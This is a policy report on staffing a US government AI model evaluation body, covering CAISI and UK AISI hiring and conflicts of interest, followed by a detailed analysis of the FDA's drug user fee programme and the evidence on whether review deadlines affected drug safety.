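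The terms of these jobs may put some people off. An appointment can last up to four years, but it may start with a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. Someone leaving a secure and much better-paid job could reasonably see that as a large risk.

These rules matter only if the agency is recruiting. CAISI's careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six of the centre's teams, including biology and cybersecurity, as "not hiring at this time".

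### Turnover at CAISSI

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November, and other staff had left too (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

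It was also unclear who ran the centre. Around April, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage it, according to the report that Reuters cited in October. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to those two.

CAISSI also lost one of its advantages as an employer in June, when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The Federation of American Scientists argues that some researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, and UK AISI offers that freedom in its job advertisements.

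Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. UK AISI had about 200 people in June, according to its *Director AISI* advertisement, so CAISI probably had fewer than 67. If half of CAISI's staff were technical, as at UK AISI, it could form about six teams of five. Six teams could screen 50 open-weight releases a year and fully evaluate ten, but only if they stopped all their other work.

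Although CAISI has few staff, Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in reports on their summer models, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That suggests UK AISI, the larger institute, is getting more done, although the companies chose what to include.

### How UK AISI recruited

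In 2024, UK AISI asked the civil service's hiring regulator for help recruiting people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that UK law lets the regulator exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it.

The regulator tried "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role without open competition. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report how it used the exemption. The regulator later raised the number of exemptions and offered the same arrangement to other public bodies. It published no hiring times, so the institute may not have come close to hiring within one week. The institute's growth to more than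 100 technical staff within three years of its launch is better evidence that the approach worked.

UK AISI has also had departures. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. An interim director took over in September 2025, and the government was still advertising for a permanent one in June 2026. But a chief research officer leads the institute jointly with the director, so it depends less on one person than CAISSI does. In the advertisement, the government asks the new director to stay for at least three years, though this is not binding.

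### Higher pay and the FDA's experience

A US agency can pay a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the government's personnel office, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. That is about half what the median software engineer earns at an AI company. The personnel office could lift that limit for selected AI posts. The America First Policy Institute also wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual pay and hiring rules, modeled on a Pentagon scheme. Twenty people would fill four of the six teams the screening system needs.

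The FDA already has a similar power. Its drug-review centre had more than 700 vacant posts in late 2016, even though company fees paid for much of its staff. That December, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which lets the agency hire scientific and technical specialists without the usual competitive hiring process and pay them up to $400,000, the president's salary. That would be enough for an AI evaluation agency to compete for new PhDs but not for senior researchers.

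That power did not protect the FDA from cuts. In April 2025 the government began laying off about 3,500 of the agency's staff, although fees supplied $3.3 billion of its $6.9 billion budget. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, reports that the layoffs spared drug reviewers but hit many of the people who supported and trained them. A hiring freeze stopped the agency from replacing reviewers who left, and a separate rule allowed it only one new hire for every four departures.

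If 20 people left a 70-person AI evaluator in a year, that rule would let it hire only five. It would then have 11 teams, but 50 full evaluations a year need at least 12. User fees therefore protect an evaluator's staffing only if the law also exempts its posts from hiring freezes and limits on replacement. Posts funded from public budgets would need the same exemption.

### Fixed terms and secondments

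A short government job may appeal to people who wouldn't give up a career in industry. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, in groups of 1,000. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. That is promising, but it doesn't show how many would accept a job or could evaluate a frontier model.

Secondments let people work for the government while keeping their original employer. US agencies can already borrow staff from universities and some non-profits and share the cost. A Pentagon programme also allows exchanges with private companies, and the America First Policy Institute wants to extend it to AI roles across government. The institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks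 Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that CAISI takes guest researchers too.

The drawback of short stays is constant replacement. If an evaluator always tries to fill its vacancies, the number of people actually working is roughly

people at work = posts ÷ (1 + time to fill a post ÷ average stay)

Suppose an evaluator has 70 posts, people stay two years on average, and finding, clearing and training a replacement takes six months. It would have 56 people at work, or 11.2 teams. Fifty full evaluations a year require 11.5 teams, so the queue would slowly grow even though the budget paid for 14. If people stayed four years, 62 would be at work and the evaluator could keep up. Cutting the replacement time to one month instead would leave 67 at work.

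An evaluation body that hires on two-year terms and takes six months to fill a post should therefore budget for about 88 posts to keep 70 people working. Short terms suit work that a newcomer can start quickly, such as building a test in a field they already know, but are less suitable for the biology lead, whose judgement every team may need.

### A national laboratory outside civil-service rules

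The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development center, a type of organisation that works for a government agency under a long-term contract but employs its own staff. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs, is one example. The new laboratory could recruit without the federal pay cap and hiring rules.

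The smaller version would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the larger version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per employee for all expenses, including equipment and offices, which is less than CAISSI's highest salary. Freedom from the pay cap would make little difference at that level of funding. To compete with AI companies for staff, the laboratory would need a much larger budget or far fewer people.

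Recent centres of this type have taken about 18 months to set up. If a mandate started before the laboratory opened, CAISI and contractors would have to do the evaluations until then. The laboratory would also need the government's trust. After concerns about how the Energy Department managed its laboratories, it tightened its oversight and drew complaints of micromanagement. The proposal is promising because it addresses both pay and hiring rules, but nobody has tried it for AI evaluation.

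### Evaluators who come from, or leave for, AI companies

The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute advertises that its senior staff include alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees may judge their old colleagues too kindly, and evaluators who hope for a job at a company may avoid embarrassing it.

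Refusing to hire such people would exclude much of the experienced workforce, and the current alternative is hardly more independent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety depend entirely on tests by AI companies or by evaluators those companies choose.

Few American or British evaluators will have worked for DeepSeek or Moonshot, but many may have worked for competitors that develop closed models. Someone who still owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could gain if a rival's open model spent months in review. To remove this conflict of interest, evaluators would have to sell their shares in every major AI developer, because keeping them away from their former employers' models would not be enough.

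US officials already often have to sell such holdings, and CAISI's recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after. But shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, and an early employee may have most of their wealth in them. The America First Policy Institute lists this as one reason AI experts hesitate to join the government.

US ethics rules generally bar officials from working on specific matters involving a company they left within the past year. Former officials may not represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally handled. Neither rule stops an evaluator from joining a developer soon after testing its model.

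The FDA deals with part of this problem by typically taking departing reviewers off work that could affect their next employer. This protects decisions from conflicts of interest but leaves fewer reviewers available. If an AI evaluation body did the same and one of its four biology specialists was about to join Meta, only three could test Meta's next open model.

A stricter cooling-off rule could bar evaluators from working for any developer whose models they had tested in the past year. That would rule out most of the obvious employers for someone with these skills, so the government might have to pay people while they waited. With a staff of 70 and an average stay of two years, 35 would leave each year. Paying each of them CAISSI's top salary for a year would cost $6.9 million, on top of about $18 million for the working evaluators. A cheaper version would apply only to people who lead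 an evaluation or sign its conclusions.

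## How does the Prescription Drug User Fee Act work?

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay more than three quarters of the cost of reviewing their products, and the FDA commits to review times in return. Most of this money comes from yearly charges on drugs already on sale, so the FDA's income depends only partly on how many new applications arrive. Congress must still put in some public money and renew the scheme every five years. The current version expires on 30 September 2027.

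### The problem in 1992

In the late 1980s the FDA took an average of 29 months to review a new drug, according to *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from ASPE, the US health department's policy office. The backlog included antibiotics, heart-failure drugs and AIDS treatments. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients went without the drugs. At the time, 70% of new medicines won approval in another country first, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

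ASPE attributes the delays mainly to a lack of money. The FDA didn't have enough staff even for its required meetings with companies, which often didn't know the status of their applications. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, stresses that the money also came in annual budgets, which made it hard to recruit and train reviewers. Review times varied widely between the FDA's divisions, so companies could not plan launches. The industry therefore wanted predictable reviews as well as fast ones.

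In 1992 drug companies, with support from patient groups, agreed to pay fees if the FDA committed to shorter reviews. The legality of such fees had long been in doubt because government guidance from 1959 held that taxes should pay for any service that benefits the public broadly, which drug review clearly does. After a Supreme Court decision clarified the law, officials concluded that fees would be legal if they covered the benefit to industry while public money covered the protection of public health. PDUFA still combines industry fees with public money.

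### Setting the total

The FDA calculates how much fee income the whole programme should have in the coming year, then divides that sum among the companies it expects to pay, rather than charging for the cost of each review. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows the calculation for the year that began in October 2025.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base, carried forward from the year before | $1,434.4 million |
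| Inflation | + $72.2 million |
| Hiring and keeping specialists | + $4.0 million |
| Workload | $0 |
| New posts agreed at the last renewal | + $4.9 million |
| Topping up the reserve | $0 |
| Other costs of projects agreed at the last renewal | + $40.6 million |
| Target revenue | $1,556.0 million |

The inflation step gives separate weights to pay and to everything else:

inflation = growth in staff costs × staff share of spending + growth in consumer prices × remaining share

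For 2026, the inflation adjustment was 5.45% × 63.0% + 4.32% × 37.0%, or 5.03%. Staff costs are measured by the FDA's average cost per full-time employee, so if that rises, the fees rise to match. An agency on a fixed budget would have to employ fewer people.

In the workload step, the FDA first forecasts how many applications, meetings and other tasks companies will bring. It converts the forecast into the number of staff needed, using records of how long such tasks have taken. Managers then judge whether the agency could hire and use the extra people, before the FDA converts the number of posts into dollars. For 2026 the FDA forecast 140 original applications, up from 127 in 2024, but decided that its expected income would cover any extra staff.

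Increases for workload, inflation and new posts all stay in the base for later years, so the FDA can hire permanent reviewers when work grows without asking for the same money again each year. The base for fiscal year 2027 is $1,515.4 million, almost 6% higher than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

### Application fees and program fees

The law requires 20% of the revenue target to come from application fees, which a company pays when it submits a new drug, and 80% from program fees, which it pays every year for each product on the market.

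application fee = 20% of target revenue ÷ expected number of applications

program fee = 80% of target revenue ÷ expected number of products

To set its 2026 fees, the FDA divided $311.2 million by 66.469 applications and $1,244.8 million by 2,815 products. The application count is a ten-year average. An application that needs no new clinical data on safety or effectiveness is charged half the fee and counts as half an application.

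The rates for fiscal year 2027, which the FDA published in the Federal Register on 30 July 2026, appear in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*:

| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Program fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company pays at most five program fees a year for the products in one approved application, or about $2.1 million at current rates. It pays no fee for a product that has an equivalent on the FDA's list of approved drugs, so the fees fall mainly on drugs that don't yet compete with generic copies.

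Relying on program fees makes the income much steadier. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of fee-paying applications varied from 45 to 82 a year. In fiscal year 2023, application fees brought in $160 million, 39% less than their share of the target, according to figures in FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*. Part of the shortfall arose because the agency forgot to subtract refunds when it estimated the number of applications. But program fees were 5% above their share, so the total was only 4% short. If application fees had been the only source of income, a 39% shortfall would have cost the program about $500 million.

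Program fees also suit the FDA's workload, because much of the work concerns drugs already on sale. In fiscal year 2024, the agency handled 127 original applications under PDUFA, along with nearly 5,000 meetings with companies and about 3,300 requests to change how a drug is made.

### Who pays less

The FDA can waive the fee for a small business's first application. Other companies can ask for a waiver or reduction if the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, for instance because they have little money, or if waiving it is necessary to protect public health. A drug for a rare disease is exempt from the application fee unless the company also wants approval for a more common condition. Some rare-disease drugs are also exempt from program fees. State and federal bodies pay no fees for drugs they submit but do not distribute commercially.

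Since the target revenue is fixed, the other companies pay for these concessions. The FDA expected to send 2,971 program-fee invoices for 2026 and to lose 97 to waivers and refunds and 59 to the rare-disease exemption. Without those 156 concessions, the program fee would have been about $419,000, so the remaining companies paid roughly $23,000 (5.5%) more per product. That is easy to bear when thousands of products share the cost, but in a scheme with a dozen payers, excusing half of them would double the fee for the rest.

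A company that resubmits a rejected application does not pay again. If the FDA refuses to accept an application for review, usually because it is incomplete, the company gets back 75% of its fee and loses the rest, about $1.15 million at the current rate. This gives companies a reason to make sure their applications are complete before submitting them.

### Keeping public money in the system

In fiscal year 2024, drug review under PDUFA cost $1.77 billion. Fees covered $1.38 billion (78%), and public money covered the other $395 million.

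The law is meant to ensure that fees add to public funding rather than replace it. The FDA may spend fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review that year, a condition known as the trigger. The minimum is the public money it spent on drug review in 1997, about $148 million, adjusted for consumer price inflation. For fiscal year 2027 it is $303 million. If Congress cut funding below that level, the FDA would also lose the use of the fees, so a small cut in public money could cost the programme well over a billion dollars.

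The trigger has not stopped the FDA from becoming more dependent on industry fees. The minimum for public funding rises only with consumer prices, while fees also rise with workload, staff costs and each new set of promises. Fees brought in $118 million in 1998, less than the public minimum, and $1.46 billion in 2025, about five times the minimum.

The spending trigger can also harm the rest of the agency. When Congress doesn't provide enough to cover inflation and pay rises, FDA may have to cut other activities, including programmes that have no fees, to keep public spending on drug review above the minimum.

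### What the fees may pay for

Congress at first allowed the FDA to spend the fees only on work before a drug's approval. It later added other activities, such as monitoring the safety of drugs after they go on sale. The fees can now pay for meetings with companies, inspections connected with a pending application, research related to drug review, and the computer systems that reviewers use. They cannot pay for work on generic drugs, which have their own fees, or for the review of advertisements once a drug is on sale. Since October 2023, the FDA has not been allowed to use the fees for furniture or building repairs.

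Staff record their time by activity so that the fees pay only for hours spent on permitted work. The FDA pools the money across permitted activities, so a company's fee does not go to the team reviewing its drug, and a reviewer's salary does not depend on any one company.

### The reserve

The FDA can spend unused fees in later years. The law requires it to keep at least 10 weeks of operating costs in reserve, and to lower the fees if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks. For 2026, one week of operating costs was $29.1 million, so the reserve had to be between $291 million and $408 million. The FDA began the year with $335 million, enough for about 11.5 weeks.

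This money can keep reviewers at work during a government shutdown, when public funding stops. It matters most if the shutdown begins at the start of October. Program fees are normally due on October 1, but companies don't have to pay them until Congress passes a law that lets the FDA collect and spend that year's fees. A shutdown that begins then delays the programme's largest source of income along with its public money. Ten weeks of reserves would last until about the second week of December.

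The FDA needs Congress's permission to spend the fees it collects. In several years between 1998 and 2009, it collected more than Congress had authorised. The excess, $78.9 million in total, is still in the account, and the agency can't use it.

The upper limit on the reserve probably explains why the fees fell for 2027 even though the base rose. In 2025, the year of the layoffs, the FDA spent about $98 million less than it collected. It forecast that the reserve would reach $522 million by the end of fiscal year 2026, well above the limit, and that it would have to reduce the fees. Companies therefore get back some of the money the agency doesn't spend, though lower fees do little to make up for a long wait for a reviewer.

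### The performance goals

In exchange for the fees, the FDA promises to finish a set share of its reviews on time. It makes these promises in a "commitment letter" that goes with each renewal of the act. The letter for 2023 to 2027 sets a goal of finishing 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six months. Priority review is for drugs that could significantly improve treatment of a serious condition.

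For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA's time limit for review starts 60 days after the company applies. The FDA uses those 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The company therefore waits about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the same figures as median approval times. For most other new drug applications, such as a new form of an existing ingredient, the time limit starts as soon as the FDA receives the application.

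With a 90% target, the agency could have missed the deadline on about a dozen of its 127 original applications in 2024 and still kept its promise. This leaves room for the occasional very difficult case. If the target were 100%, one late decision would break the promise, so managers would have a stronger reason to rush difficult cases.

The fee covers the review, whatever the result. The company pays when it applies, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it turns the drug down. To meet a goal, the agency must either approve the drug or send a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong. The Chamber complains that the FDA sends too many of these letters, often over problems at a factory, to companies whose drugs it later approves. A company can therefore get a decision on time and still wait much longer to sell its drug.

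A missed date also doesn't let the company start selling its drug. FDA's *User Fees Explained* states that reviewers continue past the goal date if they need more time. Under OpenAI's blueprint for AI evaluation, by contrast, the developer could release its model once the deadline passed. The FDA is under pressure to meet its deadlines because its performance reports are published and it knows it must soon negotiate with the same companies again.

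### Renewal every five years

Congress has renewed PDUFA six times since 1992. Before each renewal, the FDA must hold a public meeting and invite comments. It then negotiates the goals and fees with the industry's trade associations, and must publish minutes of those meetings. During the talks, it must also consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly, but they don't negotiate the agreement. The FDA publishes the draft, takes comments again, and sends a final version to Congress, which has to pass a law to put it into effect.

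Brossi, Werner and Reynolds (2026) explain in *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms* that Congress treats this law as "must pass" because the FDA depends on the money. If the authority to collect fees lapsed, the programme would have only its reserve and its public funding. The five-year limit gives Congress and the companies a regular chance to demand changes, but also gives them leverage over the agency.

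The next version, PDUFA VIII, would run from October 2027 to September 2032. Talks with industry began on 11 September 2025, and the FDA confirmed on 20 May 2026 that they had ended, according to minutes of a meeting with patient groups (FDA (2026)). The agency released the draft commitment letter in August, held a public meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October. The agreement is due in Congress by 15 January 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that, after November's midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal.

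*PDUFA VIII*, by the regional industry group MichBio, says the draft keeps the existing review times. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) says the draft would also let the FDA extend a goal date once at its discretion.

The funding would change more. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a $48.3 million cut to the base, about 3% of the 2026 target. The draft would end the separate funding for new posts and for retaining specialists, limit the workload adjustment and lower the maximum reserve. It would also set aside money to restore staffing to its 2025 level. From 2030, the FDA could reduce the fees further if an outside assessment found the programme had become more efficient.

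Other changes have little to do with the cost of reviewing drugs. A company would get half off its application fee if it had run at least one US-based early-stage trial that started after 1 October 2027. Only US-based companies could get the small-business waiver. Brossi and colleagues had expected the administration to use the talks to promote its "America First" policies, and a bill that Congress has to pass is a convenient place to put them.

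### Why the companies agreed

PDUFA has relatively few applicants, and the FDA knows who they are. The 2026 fees are based on an estimate of about 66 full-fee applications. Nobody can legally sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, so a company that avoided the fee would have to give up the US market. A few trade associations can negotiate for almost everyone who pays. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, one of the main ones, supports the new draft.

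The fees are small compared with what a successful drug costs and earns. Using data from 2000 to 2018, ASPE estimates that user fees accounted for 0.5–2.0% of what companies spent to develop a new drug, a preventive vaccine or a complex device. For a drug that sells $500 million a year, the current application fee is less than four days' sales. A company that has nothing on the market yet will find the fee much harder to pay, which is why the waiver for a first application matters.

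Delay is expensive because a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file long before they apply to the FDA. Each month in review can use up a month of sales without generic competition. For a drug with sales of $500 million a year, that month is worth about $42 million, or nine times the application fee. US law allows patent extensions of up to five years to make up for some of the lost time, so the loss may be smaller. But an extension comes at the end of the patent, when a better drug may already have replaced this one, and the company needs the income years earlier to recover its development costs.

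## Did drug user fees speed up review, and what did they cost?

Drug approvals took about half as long after PDUFA as before it, and the extra reviewers probably explain much of the speedup. Researchers still disagree about whether faster review made drugs less safe. Most of the evidence of harm concerns the deadlines that came with the fees, and an AI evaluator could charge fees without promising to meet deadlines.

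### How much of the speed came from fees?

The typical approval time fell from 34 months before the act to 16 months after it, according to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, attributes faster approval of both priority and standard drugs to the extra reviewers the FDA hired with money from the fees. But GAO also found that approval times for biologics (medicines made from living organisms) went up and down.

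Comparing review times before and after 1992 can't show which part of PDUFA mattered, because the act gave the FDA more money, deadlines, and a new reason to keep drug companies satisfied. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that experts have credited each of these. It also sees little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget before the fees began affected the speed of review.

Researchers from Harvard and the University of Michigan concluded that the programme had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). That seems to contradict GAO, but both could be right if adding reviewers speeds up review regardless of who pays them.

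Later data give this reading some support. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the approval rate, which is the chance that the agency approves a drug in a given month if it has not already done so. Each extra employee at the FDA's drug centre raised that rate by about 0.1%, after adjustments for the year, the company and the stage of the review.

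The centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. If each of the 1,354 extra employees raised the approval rate by 0.1%, the rate would almost quadruple through compounding. The published 0.1% is rounded, so the implied rise could be anything from a doubling to a nearly eightfold increase. Better computers and other improvements came as staff numbers grew, so the model may overstate the effect of staffing.

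If staffing was the main cause, a government that hired the same number of AI evaluators with tax money could expect a similar gain in speed. In practice, though, Congress had not funded enough drug reviewers before 1992, and the fees paid for them.

### How the deadlines changed the timing

PDUFA's original goals gave the FDA six months to review a priority drug and twelve months to review a standard one. After 1997, the goal for standard drugs was ten months. Companies paid fees under both sets of goals, so the change helps separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a fee.

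Carpenter and colleagues estimated the approval rate for standard drugs in each month of review. The figures below are multiples of a common baseline.

| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

FDA approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12 when that was the deadline, then in month 10 after the deadline changed to ten months. Under the ten-month deadline, the FDA approved no standard drugs in months eight and nine. Priority drugs show a similar peak. Their approval rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four, and by month eight it had fallen by a factor of 12. The rate was still high in month seven, so reviewers did not simply put aside drugs that had missed the deadline.

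This is strong evidence that reviewers respond to deadlines. It doesn't show that deadlines lead to worse decisions, because a deadline might only stop reviewers from delaying action on applications they have already finished reviewing.

### Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn linked approvals just before the deadline to later safety problems. FDA officials disputed the finding. The 2012 study covered more years and compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. Its safety analysis used 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease.

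Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. If 5% of other drugs got one, this estimate would imply that about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline did. Those drugs also had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and about 70% more safety alerts.

These estimates are imprecise. The study's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The interval for withdrawals is wide partly because withdrawals are rare.

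Bunching could cause harm because the FDA settles a drug's label near the end of a review. The label tells doctors about doses, side effects and patients who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about rushing labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once the FDA had deadlines. Drugs approved close to the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

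Much of the judgement in an AI evaluation also comes at the end, when evaluators decide whether a low score reflects weak abilities or a poor test. If they ran out of time, they could skip this check and still report a complete set of scores, and outsiders might not notice.

However, the drugs themselves, rather than the rush, could explain the later problems, because reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early while a borderline one may take all the time available. Adjusting for disease and novelty removes only part of this difference, because it doesn't account for how worrying each drug's trial results were. But the comparison group also includes drugs that took longer than the deadline, which should be at least as risky if difficulty were the whole explanation.

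Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a more basic objection from the FDA's side in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the 2012 data and said the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected the data and added such factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also taken part in the FDA's 2008 response to Carpenter, so each side was defending an earlier position.

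*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that drugs with priority review or a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily measured review information generally didn't help predict these problems. The researchers suggest that reviewers might therefore be unable to avoid them with current data. This conclusion goes a little too far, because extra review time may be most useful for studying things that are hard to measure.

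Nicholas Downing and colleagues did find a link. They followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and those approved near a deadline had significantly more safety events. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports 123 events in total over a median of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

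Rushing the final stage of review seems more likely than not to have caused problems with some drugs. But the FDA's objections make the size of the effect very uncertain, so the 6.9 figure is a poor basis for planning an AI evaluator.

### Rushing without a formal deadline

Regulators also hurry before dates that no law sets. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the US, about twice the share of an average month, and 21% across the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose in the US before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere.

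Cohen and colleagues know of no agency with a formal target for its December output. The FDA reports its approvals for a year that ends in September, so an official quota should have produced a September surge. They attribute the December surge to staff wanting to finish pending work before the new year. The surge was larger in years when an agency had approved few drugs earlier in the year.

Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. These drugs were not unusually novel, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. But side-effect reports are a rough measure, because a drug with more users gets more of them.

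The study helps separate the effects of fees from those of deadlines, because no user fee depends on whether a regulator acts in December or January. An AI evaluator would therefore still have some reason to hurry even if the law set no official deadline. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval. An evaluator of open-weight models could do the same, but it would need spare staff for the second review and would have to finish it before anyone published the weights.

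### Was faster review worth the harm?

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to compare the benefits with the harm. Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of getting drugs to patients earlier and converted it into a gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years to drugs that companies submitted during the act's first two five-year periods and that later left the market for safety reasons. They call this figure an extreme upper bound.

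The central assumption is that a drug's economic value is a reasonable guide to how much it improves health. That may hold on average, but insurers pay for many drugs, and neither doctors nor patients can easily tell how well a new one works. A widely sold drug that does little good would therefore inflate the estimated benefit.

The dollar estimates also vary between versions. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimated that faster review was worth $18–31 billion and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Subtracting the largest cost from the smallest gain would still leave a net benefit of $1.4 billion. But *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) put the gain at $14–31 billion. With the same maximum cost, the low end of that range would mean a net loss of $2.6 billion.

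The 56,000 figure is less extreme than it sounds. It is probably too high in one respect, because the FDA would have approved some of the withdrawn drugs even without PDUFA, but it also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. In Downing's sample, new boxed warnings outnumbered withdrawals by 20 to one.

A single drug can also change the answer. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 after researchers linked it to heart attacks. If a drug like that shortened 10,000 lives by ten years each, the loss would be 100,000 life-years, nearly twice the supposed maximum for all the withdrawn drugs.

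Comparing safety records before and after the 1992 act doesn't show whether user fees made drugs less safe. According to PNHP, 26.7% of drugs from the years after the act later had a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 21.2% from the years before. The difference could come from fees, deadlines, riskier drugs or a greater willingness to issue warnings. Half of all boxed warnings also came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, so the full safety record takes a long time to appear.

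Faster review also caused problems inside the FDA. In 2002 GAO reported that a smaller share of funds was available for the agency's other activities, and that reviewers had more work, less training and higher turnover. An AI testing centre that also writes standards or investigates incidents could similarly have a smaller share of its funds available for that work if fees paid only for reviews before release.

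Drug review is a poor guide to the net benefit of evaluating AI models faster. Delaying a drug can leave a patient with no treatment, while people waiting for an open-weight model can usually use a close substitute. A company can stop selling a harmful drug, but it can't recall published weights. Faster review is therefore probably less valuable for open models, and a missed danger could do more harm.

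### The capture argument

Critics argue that user fees lead to regulatory capture. They say that drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug work and negotiate the goals that come with the money, and that this influence leads staff to favour companies at the public's expense.

Companies funded 27% of the FDA's scientific review budgets for branded and generic drugs in 1993 and 75% in 2017, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

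The negotiations are just as well documented, and *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* notes that they take place in private. The effect on standards is harder to establish. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that repeated renewals have increased the industry's influence, widened the use of accelerated approval and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical data. But patient groups also wanted quicker access, and Congress had to pass each renewal, so the companies may not be solely responsible for any decline in standards.

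The bunching of approvals shows that staff respond to the goals. It doesn't by itself show favouritism, because the FDA can also meet a deadline by turning a drug down. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a refusal often just sends work back to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than an approval. The capture argument holds only if the pressure pushes reviewers towards approval.

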